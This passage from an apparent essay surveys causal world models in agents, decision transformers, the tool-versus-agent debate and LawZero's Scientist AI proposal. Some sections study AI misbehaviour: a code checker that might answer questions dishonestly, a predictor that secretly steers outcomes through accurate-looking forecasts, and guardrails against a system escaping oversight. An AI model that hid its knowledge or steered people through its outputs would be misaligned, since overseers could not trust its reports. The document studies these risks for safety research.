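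Richens and Everitt hope that people could learn from capable AI systems by extracting causal models from them. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but, according to a study they cite, did not improve scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. Extraction would be possible in principle for a system that met the theorem's conditions. But the observer would have to know all the relevant variables, including hidden ones, and be able to present the system with shifts in them, which a biologist who does not yet know which molecules matter could not do.

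The observer also has to know what the system's decisions optimise. Friedl and colleagues point out that the 2024 theorem takes the utility function as given and fixed. Suppose a correct guess of 1 is secretly worth two points and a correct guess of 0 is worth one. If setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 a probability of only 0.6, the guess switches where

2 × 0.6 × q = 1 − 0.6 × q

which is again at q of about 0.56. An observer who believed that both guesses were worth one point would conclude that the probability was 0.9. The same guesses can therefore come from different combinations of knowledge and goals.

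Asking the system directly may not reveal its causal knowledge. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that labels computer code as correct or faulty. Developers train it by comparing its labels with those of an engineer, who judges every training example correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code. During training, a system that reports its own best judgement gets the same score as one that predicts the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce either system if the method responds only to behaviour and doesn't favour one of two equally capable systems over the other. A system could thus have the causal knowledge its performance requires and still answer questions about it wrongly.

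### Decisions that affect the outcome

In many tasks, called "mediated" tasks, the decision changes the environment and thereby the score. A factory robot moves the objects it works on, and a driver's choice of lane affects the traffic. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that adaptable agents must learn the causal model in mediated tasks too. They also applied the result to multi-step tasks in which the agent sees only part of the environment.

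*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), a workshop version of their work, gives the example of an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Either rain or the sprinkler can make the grass wet. The system gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using the sprinkler. Because the system's decision affects the grass and the grass affects the score, the original proof doesn't apply.

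*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) recovers the model with the same kind of mixture as before. In a worked example, the best decision switches at q = 5/7, which gives a probability of 0.5 / (5/7), or 0.7. The paper assumes that the agent always makes the best possible decision, and Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on nearly optimal agents.

They also show that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover the full causal model of a shared environment from one robust agent's policies and use it to work out the best policies for the other agents. The other agents may have different goals, since the model describes what causes what in the environment, not what any agent should want.

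However, the procedure in the workshop version assumes that the observer already knows how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly. In the garden example, the observer could use the procedure to learn how the chance of rain depends on the month, but would already need to know the probability that the grass gets wet when the sprinkler runs, which matters more to someone deciding whether to turn it on.

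## Asking a predictor for plans

A model can give the chance of wet grass with the sprinkler on and with it off, but deciding whether to turn the sprinkler on also requires weighing the benefit to the grass against the water used. People who ask a predictor for a plan can leave this judgment to the human planners whose writing the model imitates, to a program that compares forecasts, or to a system that also carries out its choice.

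### Imitating, comparing and acting

Suppose a city wants to halve its road deaths. An official could give a base model the title page of a road safety plan and let it write the rest. The model would predict what a planner would write, including the planner's choices, such as funding lower speed limits before new crossings. Like the chess models trained on weak players' games, it might avoid some mistakes that individual planners make, but it would probably repeat the ones that most planners share.

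The official could instead list some measures and ask for a forecast of each. If the city now has 100 deaths a year, the model might forecast 70 with lower speed limits, 80 with new crossings and 105 with a ring road. A short program can then pick the best:

chosen measure = argmax over a of the expected score, given do(a)

The forecasts have to be about the effects of introducing a measure, not about cities that already have it, because a city may have built crossings in response to many deaths. The official decides how outcomes are scored, so if the official cared only about journey times, the program might choose the ring road using the same predictor.

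A system that controlled speed limits and budgets could also introduce the measure it had picked, compare the number of deaths that followed with its forecast, and change the plan. Chu and colleagues distinguish a similar series of abilities: predicting one step, comparing sequences of actions by simulating their results, and revising the model when its predictions fail. They point out that one system may use different abilities at different times.

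The base model that imitates a planner isn't an agent. It outputs words because a planner would probably write them, not because of their effects. The program that compares forecasts selects a plan for its expected outcome, but it can only display the plan, and the official decides whether to act. The official and the program together form an agent. Once the program can carry out the plans it selects, it is an agent without the official.

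A system that only displays plans could also become an agent if its score included the effects of displaying them. Suppose the program ranked proposals by how few people would die after the official had read them. A persuasive proposal for a mediocre measure might then rank above a dull proposal for a better one, and the program would be selecting wording for its effect on the official.

How close the system comes to superintelligence depends on which of these things it does. If the predictor is far better than any human at forecasting, the verdicts are roughly as follows:

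| Use of the predictor | "Most" cognitive tasks | "Essentially all" cognitive tasks | Success at goals in many environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing what a planner would write | Could qualify | Doubtful, because the plans stay close to human ones | Doesn't qualify |
| Comparing forecasts and displaying the best plan | Could qualify | Could qualify, if the comparison counts as part of the system | Qualifies only together with people who act |
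| Carrying out the plan and revising it | Could qualify | Could qualify | Could qualify |

The network may be the same in every row. A program that compares forecasts adds a basic form of the planning and means-ends reasoning in Bostrom's notion of intelligence. The comparison takes little code but can require a great deal of computation. A city that chooses one of ten measures every year for ten years has ten billion possible plans. Someone might therefore skip the forecasts and ask the model directly which plan leads to success.

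### Asking what came before success

Suppose that a safe action always pays 5, and that a gamble pays 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise loses 5. On average, the gamble pays

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5

A predictor trained on records of both actions can learn this average. But if someone asks it which action came before a payoff of 10, the correct answer is the gamble, because the safe action never pays 10. Anyone who then takes the gamble has a 90% chance of losing 5.

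The model has made no mistake. The question assumed a payoff of 10, and so assumed that the gamble had succeeded, which nobody can know before gambling. In symbols:

P(action, given the payoff) = P(action) × P(payoff, given the action) / P(payoff)

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) explain in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that a predictor asked for a plan that achieves a given payoff only reweights people's past actions by how often they led to that payoff.

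Asking what came before a payoff of 5 would produce the safe action here, but sometimes no target works. Suppose mechanics have done 1,000 repairs. A good method worked 90 of the 100 times they used it, and a bad method worked 90 of the 900 times they used it. Half of the successful repairs used the bad method, so a model asked what came before success will give each method a probability of 50%. A program that chooses between the methods with these probabilities will succeed half the time, although always using the good method would succeed 90% of the time. If the mechanics had used the good method slightly less often, the model would give the bad method the higher probability.

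The records show that one method works 90% of the time and the other 10%, which is enough to make the right decision. A prompt to a language model can go wrong in the same way. If it introduces a strategy as one that turned $1,000 into a million dollars within a year, an accurate continuation will probably describe a single reckless bet, because careful investments almost never grow that fast.

### Decision transformers

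Some systems choose their actions by this kind of conditioning. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained transformers on records of video games and simulated robots. They arranged each record as a sequence:

reward still to come, state, action, reward still to come, state, action, …

The reward still to come at each step was the total of the later rewards in the record. The network learned to predict each action from what came before it, including this total. To use the network, a program enters a high total as the target and takes the action the network predicts. It then subtracts any reward it receives from the target and repeats the process.

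Asking a predictor for plans can produce better behaviour than any in its training data. In one example, a model was trained on random walks on a network of points, where each step before the goal reduced the reward by one point. When asked for the highest possible reward, the model found the shortest routes, although none of the walks had been an attempt to find one.

The decision transformer averaged 74.7 on nine sets of robot data, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Plain imitation averaged 46.4. Conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the future reward of each action, averaged 63.9. The decision transformer did about as well as conservative Q-learning in three of four video games, but much worse in the fourth.

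Chance plays little part in these tasks. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, therefore built some tasks in which it matters. In the simplest, one action always pays 1 and two gambles lose on average. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time, although its average result is −2.5. A third of the records with a payoff of 1 contain this gamble, so a faithful model with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time and gets an average of

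1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 ≈ −0.17

In the experiment, the decision transformer averaged −0.02 even with the best target, while conservative Q-learning always earned 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the decision transformer won 57% of games and conservative Q-learning won 70%. Training the decision transformer on 20 times as much data didn't help.

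Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces the total reward in each record with an average over similar records. A network sorts the records into groups, and is trained to form groups that help predict which actions people took but not how the environment responded. Applied to the gamble that pays 10 or loses 5, ESPER should put the wins and losses in one group, labelled −3.5, and the safe actions in another, labelled 5. Choosing the highest available target, 5, then leads to the safe action.

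ESPER earned the full reward in the gambling task and won 81% of the games of 2048. It works by forecasting an action's average result, which the shortcut left out. It needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its training can be unstable.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved when ordinary conditioning is safe. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the average result falls short of the target by at most

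ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, α is the share of records that reached the target, and H is the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a tenth of the records reached the target. If ε is 0.1%, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If ε is 1%, the limit is 12, which is more than the possible 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Investment plans and medical treatments involve far more chance than an ε of 1%.

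Decision transformers have another weakness, even when outcomes don't depend on chance. Suppose some drivers have recorded trips from a village to the station, and others from the station to the airport. A method that estimates the value of each step can combine these into a route from the village to the airport. A decision transformer generally can't, because no single record contains the whole trip.

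Later methods have reduced some of these problems. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) conditions only on the part of the future that the actions control. It did better than ordinary conditioning in highly random environments, but still had trouble combining partial successes. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) generates several candidate actions, uses a separate verifier to estimate the result of each, and picks the one whose estimate is closest to the target. It therefore compares forecasts again, which decision transformers were meant to avoid.

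The weakness also appears in practice. *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) found no clear correlation between the amount of goods researchers asked the system to move and the amount it moved, though some of its transformers outperformed the rules that generated their training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists failure when outcomes depend partly on chance as one of the method's fundamental limitations.

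### Treating a model's own choices as evidence

A plan usually has many steps, so a program that follows a model's suggestions has to tell the model what it has done so far. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that this can spoil the model's later predictions, even if the model predicts recorded behaviour perfectly.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knew where the prize was. In these records, whichever box the expert opened contained the prize. Now a program uses the model to choose a box. The model doesn't have the expert's information, so it gives each box a probability of 50%, and the program picks box 1 at random. If the program adds this choice to the record as though the expert had made it, the model predicts a prize with certainty:

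P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5

The first line is right when the expert chooses, and the second is right when the program chooses. The position of the prize is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the result. The program has recorded a random choice as if it were an informed one, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

The error can persist even when new evidence contradicts it. Ortega and colleagues also describe a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a program that doesn't know which arm is best pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that arm 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. If the program records the pull as the expert's, the probability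 instead rises to 33%, so the program becomes more likely to suggest arm 3 again.

Ortega and colleagues ran the model three times with each way of recording the pulls, for 20 rounds per run. When they recorded the pulls as the expert's, the model chose the same bad arm 19 times in one run and mostly chose a different bad arm in another. When they recorded the pulls as interventions, the model tried more arms and increasingly settled on the best one.

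Language models can make the same error, because a program normally adds their output to their input in the same form as the rest of the text. If a restaurant's chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the guess becomes part of the conversation. In the training data, people who wrote such sentences had usually seen the menu, so the model may treat its own guess as good evidence of what the restaurant serves.

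The error disappears if the model can observe everything that guided the expert. This probably helped Lampinen and colleagues' network learn to experiment, since it saw all the results that guided the expert program. Ortega and colleagues also propose training in which the model makes its own choices and an expert shows what they would have done at each point. But this requires an available expert, and Ortega and colleagues considered learning the same thing from records alone an open problem.

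Asking a model what came before success can also mislead when there are confounders. At the hospital that gave a helpful treatment mainly to severely ill patients, 360 of the 650 patients who recovered had not received it. A model asked what came before recovery would therefore be more likely to answer "no treatment" than "treatment".

### Grandmaster chess without search

A system does not always need to look ahead before each decision. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*).

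Researchers took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, searching possible continuations for up to 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the estimates by ordinary supervised learning. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

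The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It can't have memorised its moves, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish with the same time limit as in the training data.

The network avoids the gambler's mistake because it predicts the result of each move instead of predicting which move came before a win. It doesn't need to search because Stockfish had already done the searching, just as the watchmaker did the optimizing for Yudkowsky's watch.

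A model that only imitates players seems to do much worse. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which learned chess from text, was rated 1755 against other chess programs, compared with 2299 for the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' networks. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The network's rating of 2299 against programs is also far below its rating against humans. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that humans tend to resign lost games while programs play them to the end, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. Stockfish was rated 2713 against programs under the time limit used to generate the training data. The researchers think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a network much better than the engine that supplied the answers.

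The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's estimates gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. Because the network also had no record of its previous moves, it sometimes switched between different ways of winning and made no progress. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. The complete player therefore sometimes used search, but only when the game was nearly won.

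No engine can evaluate every measure a city might take to reduce road deaths. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes using a learned world model instead. An agent would practise mostly inside the model, and people would use occasional real-world tests to improve both. This predictor needs no goal, because the agent is separate from it. But the agent can learn to exploit the predictor's errors as well as to do the task.

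### What long plans require

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reliably reach goals with many steps needs a world model. Research on predictors is therefore relevant to building a superintelligence that achieves goals.

They treat an agent as any rule that turns a history and a goal into an action. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between such series. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of reaching any goal up to that depth is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. By Theorem 1, anyone who knows what such an agent does for each goal can calculate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

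√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible alternatives. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70% of the time, and an observer wants to infer this figure from the robot's choices. The observer tells the robot to make ten attempts, but first to commit to either at most k successes or more than k. If the robot always picks the more likely alternative, it will choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. The observer can conclude that the door opens about 70% of the time. More attempts give a more precise estimate, so the observer can recover a more accurate model from an agent that can handle longer goals.

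For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and about 0.075 for depth 101. But for an event with a probability of 1%, the error limit at depth 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability. So an agent can be good at long tasks and still have learned almost nothing about rare accidents.

Theorem 2 shows that purely short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they must reach with their next action, need no such model. Suppose a machine has two buttons that each light a lamp with the same unknown probability. If the goal is to light the lamp with the next press, either button is a perfect choice whatever the probability is, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choice. The chess network compares only its next moves, but it is not short-sighted in this sense because it compares them by their effect on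 the final result.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

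The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of an environment whose rules never change. Like the previous section's theorem on changed conditions, it is about the information in the agent's choices, not about what happens inside the agent. But it requires the agent to have less causal knowledge. An agent that can pursue new goals in a familiar environment needs to know what its actions lead to, but it doesn't always need to know which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

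The theorem doesn't imply that a system with a world model must be an agent. A predictor can have the predictive knowledge an agent needs to carry out long plans without choosing anything itself. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to make those agents safer. An extracted model would be a predictor whose knowledge came from an agent's training.

### The dispute over tool AI

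In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about superintelligence had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both would calculate which action best increases some quantity, given the available data. An agent would then carry out the action, while a tool would display it with its likely effects and some good alternatives, as Google Maps displays a route. Karnofsky expected people to build very capable software as tools, since most software already works this way.

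Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps has an unusually easy task. Drivers care mostly about travel time and can easily judge a route for themselves. A plan to cure cancer could have countless consequences. The tool would have to determine which of them people would want to know about, and its users might be unable to check the plan. The answer would also affect the world through the people who read it, so a tool that took this into account would be choosing its answers for their effects.

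In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that a powerful search can find dangerous plans even if nothing in the system wants to do harm. In one experiment he cites, an evolutionary search for an electronic circuit that produces a regular signal instead found one that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit met the test in a way the researchers had neither intended nor ruled out. Similarly, a search for the plan with the fewest road deaths might propose closing every road.

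An official would notice that problem at once but might miss a subtler one. Suppose a program compares 1,000 plans that would each save 50 lives, using forecasts whose random errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest forecast will be about 82 lives. With only ten plans, it would be about 65. Here, a wider search raises the highest forecast without finding a better plan. Real plans differ in quality, so searching is still worthwhile, but the top-scoring plan will tend to be one whose benefits the model has overestimated or whose drawbacks the score leaves out.

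An advantage of Karnofsky's tool is that nothing happens until somebody approves the plan, so the official can first ask for more forecasts, such as how long ambulances would take under the new plan. But this check depends on people thinking of the right questions. Bostrom's objection is strongest against a system that searches widely for plans and ranks them by an incomplete score. It is much weaker against a system that answers factual questions, or one that writes what a human planner would write, since neither searches for the plan with the best result.

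Gwern Branwen objects that people will turn tools into agents. He argues that agents learn better, and that they are worth more to their owners because nobody has to approve each decision. If a program forecasts traffic every minute but an engineer needs ten minutes to approve a change to the traffic lights, most of the forecasts will be out of date before anyone can use them. The city can fix this by letting the program control the lights. The AI forecasting systems that compete on Metaculus have already moved in this direction, since many of them choose what to look up.

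Branwen's argument is persuasive about what companies and governments will want to do, particularly where speed matters. It is weaker for decisions people make slowly anyway, such as whether to build a ring road, because a few days of checking would add little delay.

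## Scientist AI: a proposal for high intelligence without goals

Agents may be worth more to their owners than tools, but they are harder to control. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world at a superhuman level without pursuing goals. They model it on an idealised theorist who works out the laws of nature and has no preference about what those laws bring about. They expect such a system to help scientists, block dangerous actions by AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

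LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is now developing the proposal. Its researchers published a non-technical overview in March 2026. In July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to give the system hidden goals.

### An estimator and a generator

The Scientist AI has two main parts. The estimator takes a question with some context and outputs a probability. The generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, which the estimator evaluates.

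A language model assigns probabilities to words, while the estimator assigns a probability that a statement is true. If someone asks a base model for the capital of Australia, the probability is split among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and other wordings, and some goes to "Sydney" because people make that mistake. The estimator would give a single probability that Canberra is the capital. Such probabilities can also help check an argument. If it has five steps, and each has a 95% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

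The ideal answers come from reasoning like Solomonoff's, except that the hypotheses are causal models, so they also predict the effects of interventions.

This doesn't remove the limits on learning causes from records. In the earlier example of two variables that agree 90% of the time, if someone sets X to 1, the ideal system would still give Y = 1 a probability of 70%. That figure is a compromise between the two possible causal directions, which the generator could at least list.

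Averaging also protects against overconfidence. Suppose two theories fit a drug's trial data equally well, but one predicts that the drug is harmless and the other predicts liver damage in 40% of patients. An ordinary network may settle on the harmless theory, since nothing in its training requires it to keep both. Averaging the two predictions gives a 20% risk, which should be enough to stop a doctor from prescribing the drug for a headache.

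Nobody can average over every causal model, so a neural network has to approximate the result. The generator helps by breaking questions into parts. If the question is whether a bridge will survive a flood, the generator might suggest asking whether a pillar is cracked. Suppose the estimator gives a crack a probability of 20%, and gives the bridge a 50% chance of surviving with a crack and 95% without one:

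0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86

If the estimator had answered 95% when asked directly, the two answers would conflict, and training is meant to remove such conflicts.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator can reject them, as a court can reject a lawyer's case. This works fully only if the estimator is perfectly consistent, so that it reaches the same answer about the bridge whichever intermediate questions the generator produces. Otherwise, the generator could change the answer by omitting the question about the pillar.

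### Labelling claims by their source

Much of the text available for training is false or written to persuade. LawZero's remedy is "contextualization", in which a program rewrites claims as records of who made them, where and when. For example, it would replace "The Sun circles the Earth", which is false, with "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun circles the Earth", which is true. The program records only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as plain facts.

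If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on that text would tend to repeat them. The Scientist AI should instead learn more about the people who make such claims.

The truth of a claim then becomes something the system has to infer. Whenever a source asserts something, the generator must include "the claim is true" among the possible causes of the assertion. Suppose a food supplement has a 50% chance of working. An independent laboratory would report that it works 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After a favourable report, the probability that it works is

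0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the manufacturer would praise the supplement whether or not it works, its advertisement leaves the probability at 50%, however many websites copy it.

Labelling could also make a system's knowledge easier to reach. To get a new cure for Alzheimer's disease from a base model, a user has to invent a document that would contain the cure and prompt the model with its opening. A user of the Scientist AI could name a compound and ask, in the form reserved for facts, whether it slows the disease. But the labels add no medical evidence, so the answer might be a probability of only 3%.

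Outside mathematics and the sciences, almost all the estimator's training records would be claims rather than plain facts. It might therefore learn to treat "the supplement works" as meaning "reliable sources say that the supplement works". The two usually agree, so the error could go unnoticed until the sources were wrong. Friedl and colleagues' code-checking system had the same problem, since it might learn only to predict the engineer's verdict.

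In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many records, including translations, measurements and contradictory claims. A hidden second meaning would have to fit all of these records and would take longer to describe, so training should favour the plain meaning. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing, for example by comparing answers about what is true with answers about what people say. They also acknowledge that their method only partly solves the problem, because a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words. They specify what the labelling program must achieve but don't supply a finished one.

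### Training that ignores an answer's effects

Under consequence invariance, training never rewards an answer for its effects. It can reward the estimator for predicting effects correctly, such as how many people would leave a town after a flood warning, but it can't favour one version of the estimator because that version's warnings led more people to leave.

This rules out reinforcement learning from users' approval. Less obviously, it also rules out saving several versions of a network during training and keeping the one that did best after release. Developers may add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

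Next-word training on existing text also doesn't reward a model for the effects of its predictions. The Scientist AI extends this property to a system that has to predict the effects of its own answers. The source labels are meant to keep it from imitating the goals of the people who wrote the text.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the exact definition with an extreme case. A marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn, and its chance of moving right equals the predictor's published forecast, provided that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate. A predictor with a hidden preference for position 10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was left of 10 and 25% whenever it was right of 10. The marker would drift toward 10 and stay near it, and checking for forecasting errors would not reveal the preference.

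The definition can be used to test for a preference by swapping futures that the evidence does not distinguish. Here, left and right are mirror images around position 0, so a predictor without preferences should treat them alike. If it forecasts a 75% chance of moving right from position −3, it must forecast a 75% chance of moving left from position 3. The predictor that prefers position 10 fails this test because it forecasts a move to the right from both positions.

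A predictor that steered toward position 0 would pass the symmetry test, since 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They require only the training procedure to be symmetric, because an unfinished network will have lopsided errors by accident. Their definition is hard to check from a system's answers, so outsiders would need to inspect how the developers trained it.

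### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.1 when the published forecast of failure is below 0.5, and with probability 0.9 otherwise, because a high forecast makes depositors withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both be accurate, and both have an average logarithmic penalty of about 0.33, so accuracy alone gives no reason to publish the one that makes failure less likely.

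Scoring forecasts for accuracy can even favour the worse outcome. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.99 instead, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.99 are both accurate, but their average penalties are about 0.50 and 0.06, because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict. A training procedure that scored forecasts by what happened after publication would therefore reward the forecast that makes the bank more likely to fail.

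LawZero's remedy, which builds on earlier work on question-answering AI, is to ask only counterfactual questions during training. The developers don't ask the estimator for its forecast. They ask what the probability of failure would be if the published forecast were some number q, and they repeat the question for different values of q:

P(failure | do(publish 0.1)) = 0.1

P(failure | do(publish 0.9)) = 0.9

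Each question has one correct answer, so the estimator has nothing to choose. The choice of what to publish passes to the scaffold, the software around the estimator, which looks for a forecast that would remain correct after publication:

q = P(failure | do(publish q))

Both 0.1 and 0.9 satisfy this, so the scaffold needs another rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If this means the least confident forecast, it doesn't settle the choice, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally confident. The July paper also allows a rule that picks the less harmful forecast, which would be 0.1. Such a rule expresses a preference about the world, but people can read and change it.

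Sometimes no forecast remains correct once it is published. Suppose an epidemic has a probability of 0.8 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise, because a high forecast persuades people to get vaccinated. The scaffold could publish the forecast with the smallest error, 0.5, but it would still be off by 0.3. Telling a health minister both conditional probabilities in private would be more informative.

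Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering these counterfactual questions accurately as an open problem. One difficulty is that nobody can publish two different forecasts for the same bank and compare the results. Past forecasts don't resolve this, because forecasters tend to publish high figures for banks that are already in trouble, which makes a bank's condition a confounder. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and training on the results. It isn't clear that a network could learn from these how real depositors would react.

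The 2025 proposal contains a simpler version, in which users ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. For the epidemic, the answer would be a probability of 0.8, which a health minister needs in order to decide whether a vaccination campaign is worthwhile. Publishing this forecast would make it inaccurate by lowering the real probability to 0.2, but that is a problem only for someone who wants to know what will happen after publication. The version with q is better for that person, if the estimator can answer it.

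### The safety theorem of July 2026

The ideal predictor has no goals, but a network that approximates it might acquire some during training. The 2025 proposal argued that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and that ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. That argument applies to the theories the ideal predictor considers, not to the parameters of a network, while the 2026 theorem is about the network.

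To apply it, people name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing any answer, a guardrail uses the estimator to calculate how much the release would raise the odds of that event compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the odds of harm by more than a second limit over the whole period of use. In the cases the theorem is meant for, a predictor could be dangerous only by underestimating the harm in many of its answers, or by underestimating it enormously.

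Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from the ideal one by the training penalty. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks, before training. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band. At every step of training,

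P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines once C exists. The theorem is reassuring only if C × R is small, and the arguments that it is small are informal.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users, but only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour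 dangerous ones only by accident.

Real mistakes often have a common cause. A network that generally underrated slow psychological harm might approve all 10,000 replies for that reason alone. If 1% of the networks in a band had this flaw, 1% of the band would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues offer their figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. They also require training to include enough questions about harm, which should penalize such a general flaw. But they concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training barely penalizes the relevant mistakes.

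Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a realistic network. R is particularly hard to measure because randomly initialised networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't just sample from the bands that matter most. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

The theorem also leaves out several kinds of danger:

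- People might misuse an honest predictor.
- The predictor might make honest mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
- An agent built on top of the predictor might cause harm.
- Attackers might craft questions to mislead it, or several predictors might interact badly.

Moreover, the theorem measures danger by the ideal predictor's beliefs. If nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, even the ideal predictor would approve a recipe that contains it. Calling the ideal predictor safe also assumes that individually acceptable answers don't add up to something unacceptable. If each answer raised the odds of a disaster by 5%, and the increases compounded, 100 answers would raise them about 130-fold.

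LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the result, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of hidden goals, since the deception they require would make the predictor less accurate, but it isn't true of misuse, because an AI that predicts a poison's effects more accurately is also more useful to a poisoner.

### Designing experiments and supporting agents

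A scientist has to find new evidence as well as interpret old evidence. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor can help design experiments, because the value of an experiment can be worked out from predictions. Take X and Y again, with equal weight on each causal direction. If someone sets X to 1 and observes Y, the expected gain in information about the direction is

H(0.7) − ½ × H(0.9) − ½ × H(0.5) ≈ 0.15 bits

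where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. A program could make this calculation for many possible experiments and show researchers the most informative ones. Nobody can list every possible experiment, so the proposal adds a separately trained generator of experiments, with a guardrail to reject dangerous ones. People would then decide which to carry out.

According to the 2026 overview, the Scientist AI has no drive to experiment. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages between them and does nothing to find out which is right. This is compatible with the earlier claim, since ranking experiments on request doesn't require curiosity. But a biologist who notices a strange result may drop her project to pursue it. If she asks, the Scientist AI could tell her how surprising the result is and which test would best explain it, but a person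 would have to decide whether the question deserves a year's work.

The 2025 proposal warns that a user could also make the system part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding the results back in. The overview claims that users have no way to give the system a drive to experiment, but this can be true only of the estimator itself, since a program around it could supply the drive.

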